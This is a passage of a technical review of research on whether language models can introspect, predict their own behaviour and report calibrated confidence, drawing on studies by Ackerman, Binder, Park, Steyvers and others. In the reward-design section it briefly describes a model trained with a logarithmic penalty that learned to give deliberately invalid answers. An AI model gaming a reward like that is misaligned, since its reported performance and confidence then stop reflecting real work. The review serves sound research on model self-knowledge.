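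Every model was more likely to change an answer it had been unsure of, which fits the simpler explanation that the models treated the message that their answer was wrong as a clue about the question. A model that predicted its own answer should have found the confident ones easiest to avoid. Ackerman remarks that the models seem, at the least, to simulate themselves differently from people. Researchers could test the simpler explanation by telling a model that *another* model's answer was wrong and checking whether it switched just as often.

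### What differences between companies can show

All three models that passed on both question sets came from OpenAI, and models of similar overall ability often performed very differently. Ackerman infers that post-training may help develop these abilities. He adds that models from several companies succeeded at the Delegate Game, which suggests that particular training methods do not fully explain them.

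The inference is reasonable but weak, because companies also use different pretraining data, architectures and model sizes, any of which could produce the same differences. The three OpenAI models may also share much of their training, so they may not be independent cases.

The study did not include base models, so it cannot show where the ability came from. On the elicitation view, every base model may have had the signal, and OpenAI may have trained its models to act on it more readily. On the creation view, OpenAI's post-training may have built the ability. On the association view, the results may reflect differences in what each company rewarded. Training could also change a model's bias towards answering, and so how often it delegates, without affecting what it knows about itself. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to give the same game to a base model and to copies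 saved after SFT, DPO and RL, with solved examples in the prompt so that the base model could play.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider

If a model has private information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this outsider test prominent in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be if they had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

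Before training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a guesser that always gave the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same examples. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

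A second experiment changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o model trained in self-prediction by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved self-prediction. Where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The advantage did not extend to every task. The models could not beat the simple guesser when the reply was long, such as when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to hints or to the question "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama slightly better, at 76.5%.

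Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing the reply internally and then reporting the requested property. This would explain why the models failed when replies were long and why their predictions changed with their behaviour. But Singh and colleagues point out that simulation provides private information without any representation of the model's own state. The model could arrive at "Fuji" and give the word's second letter without treating the word as information about itself.

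### Testing against a near twin

A model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, which could explain the advantage without any special access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by testing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training.

Song and colleagues measured each model's preference between two sentences both by the difference in the log-probabilities it gave them and by its answer when asked which was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but after controlling for similarity, Song and colleagues found that no model had an advantage in predicting itself. They found the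 same when models chose the next word of a text, even when the text was nonsense and had no correct next word.

These models had received no training in self-prediction, so the result does not directly refute Binder and colleagues. It does offer another explanation for their finding, which is that Llama could run its own network, whereas GPT-4o had to learn from examples how Llama behaves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a similar view. It accepts that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but denies that this shows awareness of their own processing.

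*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with as little computation. It compares a model that infers its state from its own text to a patient who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer. In the paper's experiment, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, was high or low. They nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They were no better than chance at judging the actual setting, and no better than other models that read the same sentences. But temperature is a hard test because it is applied only after the network has computed its probabilities, so a model can detect it only from the chosen words.

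### Later outsider tests

Later results are mixed, and the positive ones did not compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a very similar model. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models with no special training tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the comparison did not control for similarity between models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer. All the other models came from different model families, which makes it more likely that the advantage came from similarity.

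*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to describe their own internal processes did so better than other models trained on the same task, even more capable ones. Explanations of internal features were also more accurate the more closely the explaining model resembled the model being explained.

In two studies, models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour, even over unrelated models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how their own and each other's behaviour would change under altered conditions. Training helped considerably, but the outside model did as well as the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the outside model did better than the model itself when given the same record. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the model's behaviour, compared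 with 0.19 for the model's own predictions.

The evidence for an advantage is therefore strongest for short outputs that a network can compute in one step. An advantage is doubtful for broader tendencies, where self-knowledge would be more useful.

Ordinary training can also produce correct self-predictions by association. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to begin its replies to 500 ordinary questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at predicting its first word, without being trained on that task. It could answer correctly by recalling the associated word, because the test question contained the original prompt, which training had already linked to that word, and allowed only 50 possible answers. Naphade and colleagues instead take the result as an explanation of how models learn to introspect.

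### Reporting and controlling activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked models about their activations directly. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They chose a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences by how far each one moved the activations along it. Given some labelled sentences in its prompt, the model had to label a new one. In another task, it had to shift its activations up or down along that direction.

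In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that models often did better than chance, but only for a small part of the space of possible activations. Performance depended on how many examples the prompt contained, whether the direction in activation space had a recognisable meaning, and how much of the variation in activations it explained. The models learned from the prompt, without any change to their weights.

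However, the labels may also be predictable from the text. The sentences described actions, some of them morally wrong, so any reader could work out the labels produced by a direction that separates right from wrong. When Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direction derived from randomly shuffled labels, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. For directions found without labels, simple classifiers given only the words' initial representations did at least as well as the model.

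These controls remove most of the evidence that models can report their activations, but they do not prove that models can't. A model might be able to monitor meaningful directions but not arbitrary ones, just as people cannot report most of what happens in their brains.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to conflicts between what a model has learned and a false claim in its prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome". The model had to report how strongly it represented each belief internally. When the researchers altered its activations to favour the false answer, its reports shifted to match. But Singh and colleagues could predict the labels at least as well from pairs of names alone, such as "France" and "Rome". If the model also relied on the names, altering its representation of a name would shift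 its reports even if it did not monitor its beliefs.

Tests of control have the same weakness. A model that must raise a measure related to morality can do so by writing about kindness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) used a stricter design, meant to ensure that only the model had access to the target, and found significant control in only some settings across four open models. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates three explanations for such control. A model could choose sentences by noticing which earlier ones scored well, which an outsider could also do, choose them by consulting its own activations, or change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. If the measure still moves when another model writes the sentences, the model cannot be moving it by consulting its own activations to choose them. As the title indicates,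 the control that remained was limited.

### ChatGPT and the uncertainty response

In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) based a test on the animal uncertainty response but left out the option to decline. GPT-4 (2023) and 87 people answered 60 questions about Japan and rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after each one. The researchers varied the uncertainty by giving 20 questions two options, giving 20 four options and leaving 20 open-ended. GPT-4 answered the full set 87 times.

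| | Accuracy: people | Accuracy: GPT-4 | Mean confidence: people | Mean confidence: GPT-4 | AUROC: people | AUROC: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 87% | 72% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Four options | 73% | 88% | 70% | 97% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Open-ended | 52% | 78% | 56% | 93% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

With four options, GPT-4's AUROC was below chance because it was more confident in its errors (99%) than in its right answers (96%). Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognition compared with people, or at least that its metacognition works very differently.

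The low figure is based on few questions. GPT-4 missed only two or three of the 20 four-option questions on each run, and its accuracy varied so little between runs that it probably missed mostly the same questions each time. Repeating those 20 questions 87 times cannot show how it would do on others. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 was almost as good as people at separating right answers from wrong ones, and this result deserves at least as much attention. GPT-4 also made little use of the question format, an obvious public cue. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on open-ended questions than on four-option ones, but its confidence was only four points lower.

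### Comparing questions that look alike

The within-type test measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among questions that an observer could not tell apart. Yoshizawa and colleagues came closest to running this test by keeping the formats separate, but 20 questions of one format can still differ visibly in difficulty.

Some of the relationship Ackerman found between entropy and delegation would probably survive stricter tests, at least in the best models, but the weaker relationship between correctness and delegation might not. His controls cover broad categories, and two physics questions of the same length can still differ in ways any physicist would notice. Entropy can also reflect the question's difficulty, since a question that leaves one model undecided may leave others undecided. Researchers could swap estimates between models, as Koriat did between students,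 and check whether another model's entropy predicts delegation as well as the model's own entropy does.

The Second Chance Game and the predictions of single words or letters would be stronger evidence that models consult their own states, because the type of question does not reveal which answer a model will give. But models can also succeed at these tasks by treating the message as a hint or by computing the reply. The reports of activations would mostly not be evidence of this, since the text alone predicts the labels.

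The best evidence about a model's knowledge of its own correctness comes from questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B were about equally good at predicting either model's success from the question alone. But Ashuach and colleagues found that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a model can predict another's success well by estimating its own chance of being right.

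They removed this advantage by testing only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions, a probe on a model's own activations predicted its success better than a probe on the other model's activations. The improvement was modest, at about 5%, and grew in the later layers. They found no improvement on mathematics questions.

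This selection puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any signal that the outsider will succeed now leads to the wrong prediction. But such a signal would be the outsider's private information about its own success. So on factual questions, some private information about correctness probably remains.

Whether models act on that information is less clear. If the models in the Delegate Game had relied on it, they should have done better on factual questions than on reasoning ones, but Ackerman found no significant difference. A direct test would have two models play the game on questions that only one of them can answer. If they consult their own knowledge, each should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest.

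## Whether trained self-monitoring transfers to new tasks

Ackerman tested models without training them further. Researchers can also train a model to report its confidence on one task, then check on which other tasks its reports are accurate. Brown did much the same with monkeys that could decline to answer. This behavior transferred poorly to the first new task and better to later ones.

### Five steps away from the training task

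A transfer test is more informative when it removes more of the cues that a model could use if it had learned only associations. The table lists possible changes between training and test, roughly from smallest to largest. The response format is the form of the reply, such as a percentage or "Yes". The kind of judgement is what the model has to decide, such as how sure it is of one answer or which of two questions it would get right.

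| What changes | Elicitation view | Creation view | Association view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, on the same subject | Works | Works | Works, because the trained cues are still there |
| Subject | Works wherever the base model had a signal of its own errors | Works if training was varied enough to build a general process | Works only where the old cues still go with errors |
| Response format | Works, perhaps after a few examples | Works if the new process is not tied to one kind of reply | Works only if the new prompt resembles the old one |
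| Kind of judgement | Works, since one signal can serve both judgements | Works if both judgements can use the new process | Works only if one cue settles both judgements |
| Declining, after training only in stating confidence | Works once the model has a reason to decline | Works if the new process can also guide choices | Fails unless the model already links the same cues to declining |

Success on new questions does almost nothing to distinguish the three views, because all of them predict it. The later steps are better tests, but the association view can also explain success at each of them. Suppose a model has learned in training only to give low confidence on questions that look obscure. It could recognize obscure questions in medicine as well as in history, pick the less obscure of two questions, or decline the more obscure one. It might therefore pass every step without consulting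 its memory.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) shows how much task difficulty shared across models can explain. Researchers trained three models that read both images and text to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. The average accuracy of other models was enough to predict which of two kinds of task a trained model did better on for 94% to 98% of pairs, because most of the difference in difficulty is common to all models. On pairs where a trained model did better on the kind where other models had lower average accuracy, its own predictions were right only 39% to 63% of the time, which is about chance.

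Self-monitoring can also appear to transfer when a model is actually using other information inside the network. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models learned by SFT to report the strength of an internal signal. Their reports tracked the signal well on ordinary text but poorly when the researchers changed it directly, apparently because the models had learned to use other information that normally accompanies it. Including such direct changes in the training fixed most of the problem.

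### Stating a number and comparing two questions

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer to new subjects and to a new kind of judgement. They sampled ten answers to each training question from GPT-4.1-mini and from Llama 3.1 70B, and measured consistency as the share that matched the most common answer. They then used SFT to teach one copy of each model to state a numerical confidence. The target was the model's accuracy on questions with the same consistency, plus a little noise. On hard multiple-choice questions, eight matching answers out of ten might mean an accuracy of only 35%. They trained another copy to compare two questions and name the one with the more consistent answers.

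The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of these kinds, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence rose considerably, from 0.53 to 0.77 in mathematics. Its accuracy barely changed, so greater skill cannot explain the gain. The next table gives the AUROC on three subjects not included in the training.

| New subject | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
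|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training in stating confidence helped on all three, though less than on the familiar subjects. Calibration did not always improve. On misconceptions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.18. Training in comparing questions did not help the model state its confidence, nor did training in stating confidence help it pick the question with the more consistent answers. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines rather than two ways of expressing one signal.

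This failure is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the elicitation view, in which training gives the model access to a signal that any judgement can use. It is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned which questions look hard, since that knowledge should also help with both judgements. The result fits better with the idea that training adjusts the link between some signal and one particular reply. Training on both tasks raised the AUROC on new subjects by a further 0.03 on average, but it probably also gave the model more examples. In Llama, training on both tasks improved stated confidence but made the comparisons worse.

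The useful training signal seems to be the consistency of the model's answers. When Steyvers and colleagues used raw consistency scores as targets, without checking any answers against a key, the trained model separated right answers from wrong ones just as well but was less well calibrated. The model had learned from the answer key what confidence levels to state, but its ranking of answers came from its own behaviour.

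In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy, but in other domains it tracked how consistent their answers were. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data. The early, general ability is what one would expect if training exposed an existing signal, while the later, local one looks more like a learned association, so a single course of training may both expose an existing signal and create a new association. Tracking consistency is less useful for catching confident errors, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent.

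### From "Do you know?" to "I don't know"

Park and colleagues trained their models only on yes-or-no reports about English trivia and then changed the questions, the language, the format and the facts. They measured discrimination by d′, which compares how often a model says "Yes" when its answer is right with how often it says "Yes" when its answer is wrong. This corrects for a general tendency to say "Yes". A d′ of zero means the replies don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers treat 1 as moderate.

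The reward depended on two separate conversations, one with the question and one asking whether the model knew the answer. Park and colleagues argue that ordinary gradient training handles this badly, since it adjusts a model one reply at a time. They used an evolution strategy instead. In each of 750 generations, they made 32 variants of the model by adding random noise to all its weights, scored every variant on 256 questions, and updated the weights θ:

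new θ = θ + α × average of (Fᵢ × εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the noise added to variant i, Fᵢ is how far its score was above or below the mean, in standard deviations, and α sets the size of the step. The weights therefore move towards noise that led to above-average scores and away from noise that led to below-average ones. GRPO, a standard form of RL, also produced the effect, raising d′ from 0.20 to 0.70 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.93 for the evolution strategy.

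| Test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the training source | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Factual questions from another source (FreebaseQA) | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Questions in Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| School science problems | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Invented facts | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The gain was largest on other trivia questions and much smaller on science problems that need reasoning. The model answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly in each of the other languages, so the figures for those languages are based on few correct answers.

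Park and colleagues also tested declining, which the training had not covered. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they did not know the answer. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the choice to answer or decline matched whether it knew the answer on 60% of questions before training and 78% afterwards. But unlike d′, this measure does not correct for a general tendency to decline, so a model that is usually wrong can improve its score just by declining more often. A stricter score counted only questions on which the model's accuracy, its yes-or-no report and its choice to answer or decline all matched. The smaller model improved from 31% to 46% on this score, but a model with the same accuracy would have scored 58% by always claiming ignorance and always declining. The models' behaviour changed in the right direction, but these figures are weak evidence that the models declined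 on the right questions.

Transfer in the opposite direction failed. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, an existing method that teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. The model's score on the method's own measure of success rose from 15% to 93%. But when they asked the model whether it knew the answers, its d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning it had become slightly more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right.

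The test with invented facts is the most informative. A model that relies on its track record should not notice when someone teaches it new answers. Park and colleagues taught the smaller model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, after which it got about half of the questions right. They then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia, never asking whether it knew anything about the fictional events. Its d′ on those events still rose from 0.20 to 0.65. If the half to teach was chosen arbitrarily, no outsider could have told from the questions which ones the model had learned.

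They present this as a control for familiarity, but the lessons had made half the questions familiar. The model may have recognised a question it had seen before without checking whether it could recall the answer. That recognition would still be a private cue, because a model that had not had the lessons could not use it. This is hard to explain on the association view if that view is limited to cues in the question.

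### Pointing to the altered sentence

Transfer may be easier to interpret when researchers control the internal state that a model reports. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) showed Llama models ten sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to identify that sentence. To test transfer, they gave the models two sentences, made an injection into the activations for each, and had the models pick the sentence with the stronger injection.

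Before training, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, found the altered sentence 9.6% of the time, averaged over many layers and injection strengths, which is about chance. After training on roughly 2,000 examples, it found the sentence 60.6% of the time. The abstract also reports transfer to the second task, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%.

That second result is weak evidence for transfer. With two sentences, chance is 50%, so training brought the model from well below chance to about chance. The 52.2% also comes from a different version of the training, in which the model had to name the injected concept too. The version that reached 60.6% on the first task scored 47.8% on the second. There is better evidence for transfer at the most favourable layer and strength, where accuracy on the second task rose from 49.9% to 100%. But both prompts ended by asking for a sentence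 number, so a model that had learned to pick whichever sentence stood out most would do well on both tasks.

Hahami and colleagues say both that their training unlocks a latent capacity and that it teaches the model a general mechanism for reading disturbances in its own activations. Their data support the first description for the larger models. Before training, the versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters already found the altered sentence every time at their best settings, and training made them succeed at more settings. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), an earlier study from the same group, also reported accuracy of up to 88% without such training.

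For the smallest model, the data fit better with training having taught the ability than with training having unlocked it. This model gained the most, but before training it never exceeded 15.4% at any setting, so the word "unlocks" has the least support here. Hahami and colleagues infer that even this model already contained what they call the representational substrate for introspection. But Rubin and colleagues found that even an untrained network carries a trace of the injection. Before training, their linear probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% expected from guessing, and in other networks with random weights some trace survived 256 tokens of further text. To separate unlocking from teaching, Hahami and colleagues would have had to show that the small model could use the trace before training, for instance by giving it solved examples in its prompt.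 All three of their models had also already been trained as assistants, so the results can't show what pretraining contributed.

### Explaining behaviour that the training labels got wrong

Another way to test for transfer is to keep the task the same and change the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. They ran the model with and without the hint to find the correct explanations, then trained it to give those explanations. The model's answers changed somewhat during this training, despite a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, but the training explanations still described its old behaviour.

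When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model gave the explanation that matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The rate was 82% in a task about moral judgements and 63% in one about refusing requests. A model that merely imitated its training examples would have kept describing the old behaviour. The training had never included a label for the new behaviour in these cases, and it had often included the wrong kind of label for very similar ones.

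Guo and colleagues then trained Qwen on explanations from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. The correct explanations for the two models matched on only 53% of questions. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. If Qwen had only been imitating its training data, its explanations would have fitted Llama's behaviour better.

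The new behaviour might simply have been easier to predict. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the changed model explained itself. Because the copy started from the same weights, it is much more similar to the changed model than the outside models in most tests of self-prediction are to the models they predict.

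The model could even explain entirely new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations, while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary questions. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A copy that had not been trained on the nonsense questions did no better than chance at explaining the answers.

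These results are strong evidence that the explanations depend on the same processing as the answers. When the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89. However, the model could do all this by working out what it would say without the hint and reporting the result, as models may have done when they predicted single letters of their replies. That requires access to its own processing but no judgement of how reliable the processing is. The effect also has limits that Guo and colleagues do not fully understand. It reversed when they removed the penalty for drift. In one experiment it occurred only when the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour at least 70% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the success of Llama's labels.

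### What wide transfer can prove

It is tempting to infer from wide transfer that the signal was there all along. Trivia questions in English say nothing about Spanish or about fictional events. If training on them improves a model's reports about both, the part that generalises must apparently have come from somewhere else, and pretraining is the obvious source. Park and colleagues also found that the tenth of the weights that changed most accounted for about three-quarters of the gain in their smallest model, as if training had only needed to connect existing parts. (A tenth of that model is still about 150 million weights.)

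But a mechanism created by training could transfer just as widely. Every question passes through the same network, so a process trained to check how strongly one answer outweighs the others would also work on unfamiliar subjects. Varied training should favour such a process, and some evidence suggests it does. Hahami and colleagues' smallest model scored 60.6% on the first task when they varied the injection layer, but only 28.2% when they kept it fixed. The creation view predicts this, though a defender of the elicitation view can answer that variety merely helped the model find the right signal among many that happened to work.

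Narrow transfer is also hard to interpret. The separate routines that Steyvers and colleagues found could be two new mechanisms or two new links to a single signal that the model had before training.

Measuring the base model on the same transfer tasks, before any of this training, would separate the two views. If training only exposes a signal, the trained model should do well where the base model already had usable information and poorly elsewhere. If it does well where sensitive tests of the base model find nothing, training has built something. Prompts suit such tests because they leave the weights unchanged. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a prompt containing a document about introspection made a model's replies more informative about which of nine concepts they had injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17. No training took place between the two measurements,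 so it can't account for the gain. But when Guo and colleagues gave their untrained model solved examples, it explained its behaviour correctly only 14% to 18% of the time.

Park and colleagues provide a small part of the missing comparison. The base version of their smallest model had a d′ of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the finished assistant they started training from. Some of the gain from their training may therefore have come from recovering an ability that earlier post-training had hidden.

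Their confidence scores support the same conclusion. If confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong answers, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Before training, the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.67, or a d′ of about 0.63. Afterwards the AUROC was 0.75, or a d′ of about 0.96. On this rough conversion, about two-thirds of the trained model's discrimination was already present in its probabilities before training, though its replies showed little of it then. The model with 3 billion parameters started from a lower AUROC of 0.60, or a d′ of 0.36, and ended at about the same level as the first model. Training seems to have added more there, but the smaller model's accuracy also rose by 15 points, which makes its AUROCs before and after training hard to compare.

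The main experiments by Steyvers, Park, Hahami, Guo and their colleagues all started from models that had already been trained as assistants. The most direct test would be to teach a base model invented facts that answer half of a set of questions, show it solved examples of "Do you know the answer?", and then ask it that about every question in the set. If its replies separated the two halves as well as the trained assistant's did, then the internal signal of whether it knows an answer, and the link between that signal and its reports, would both have existed before post-training.

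## How much depends on what was rewarded

Besides testing whether training transfers to new tasks, researchers can keep the task fixed and change the reward, which helps show what a model needed from its training. They have rewarded models for stating their confidence accurately, for answering correctly, and at random.

| Reward | Elicitation view | Creation view | Association view |
|---|---|---|---|
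| For accurate confidence | Reports soon separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the base model's own signal does | Reports come to separate them better than anything measurable in the base model | Reports follow visible features of the question and fail where those features mislead |
| For correct answers only | The signal survives inside the model, whether or not its reports use it | No self-monitoring develops, unless checking its work helps the model to answer | Reports bear no steady relation to success, because no reward linked them |
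| At random | Reports may improve if training happens to make use of the signal more common | No improvement | No improvement |

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the usual reward for a right answer with a Brier penalty. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

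The best confidence q to report is still p, the chance of being right. A model that reports p gets an average reward of p − p × (1 − p), or p², so answers more likely to be right always get a higher average reward, and the model never gains by failing on purpose. Some other scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right gets a lower average reward than a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with that penalty chose an invalid answer almost every time, though this did not happen when the same penalty was used on ordinary questions.

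The main experiment applied RL to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with no SFT or DPO in between, so RL must have produced any changes. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, which supplies paragraphs of text and asks questions that need facts from two of them. One copy of the model received the combined reward and wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Another received a reward only for correct answers. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

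| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, elsewhere | AUROC, elsewhere | Calibration error, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The combined reward barely lowered accuracy, and discrimination was as good on unfamiliar datasets as on HotpotQA. Calibration transferred less well. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidence in them added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but to more than 100% elsewhere.

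In two-thirds of the training examples, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, and any careful reader could notice the gap. The test questions kept both paragraphs, so missing paragraphs cannot explain the AUROC of 0.69, although other visible signs of difficulty could.

As a partial check, Damani and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the correctness-only model's answers and predict which were right. Its AUROC was 0.66 on HotpotQA, a little worse than the combined-reward model's own reports, and 0.58 on unfamiliar questions, where it was much worse. When they repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, the second network did better than the combined-reward model on mathematics (0.78, compared with 0.67) and slightly worse elsewhere. The comparison is also uneven, because the two networks judged different sets of answers.

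The experiment is weaker evidence than it could have been on whether reinforcement learning creates self-monitoring or elicits it. The base model followed instructions poorly, so its AUROC of 0.54 may reflect trouble with the format. Its token probabilities would have been a better measure of the capacity it already had, but the comparison doesn't include them.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

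A model can also judge how good its own confidence reports are. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) built this judgment into training in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their models attached a confidence score to each sentence they wrote. The scores were trained mainly to match how consistent the model's sampled answers were, though correctness, ordinary calibration and format also earned rewards.

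The model then predicted what share of its confidence scores would match its consistency. If G is the predicted share and F the actual one, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

Z = 1 − (G − F)²

When an answer's scores matched consistency better than the average for its prompt, training multiplied that advantage by 1 + Z. An advantage of 0.2 became 0.4 after a perfect self-assessment and 0.35 after one that was wrong by half the scale. The extra weight applied to the answer and its scores, so any improvement in the self-assessment was indirect.

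Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset, PopQA, and tested on ten datasets. The table shows how closely a model's expressed confidence matched the consistency of its answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Special prompting | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SFT | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| RL without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
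| RL with self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Prompting and SFT produced hedges in words, whereas the RL rows are for numbers. Rewriting the numbers as hedges hardly changed the results.

The paper reports gains of up to 63% over standard RL. That figure comes from Qwen, which standard RL made slightly worse, and the gain for Llama was only 9%. After standard RL, Qwen scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on its worst dataset, much as the association view would predict. With self-assessment, it scored at least 0.82 on all ten datasets. But one model's failure to generalize is weak evidence that self-assessment determines whether a model learns a narrow habit or a general skill, especially since standard RL transferred well for Llama.

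Using consistency as the target also limits what the scores mean, because consistency cannot reveal a mistake that the model always makes. Given Yax and Oudeyer's results, wide transfer is less surprising for consistency than it would be for correctness. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

### Rewarding only correct answers

A reward that depends only on correctness gives a model no reason to raise or lower its stated confidence. Yet in Damani and colleagues' experiment, the confidence of the model trained with this reward rose to nearly 100%. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on HotpotQA and on each of the other datasets, so it must have claimed near certainty almost every time. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's only because it got more answers right.

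This model had never stated a confidence during training, so the researchers added an unfinished sentence about confidence to its output and let the model complete it. Its constant reply might therefore be a failure to report a signal that was still there. The signal was still there on HotpotQA, where the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the reports of the model trained to state its confidence. The AUROC was 0.60 on the other datasets. It was only 0.52 in the mathematics experiment, perhaps because a model that has just worked through a calculation gives the tokens of its result a probability close to 1 whether or not the result is right.

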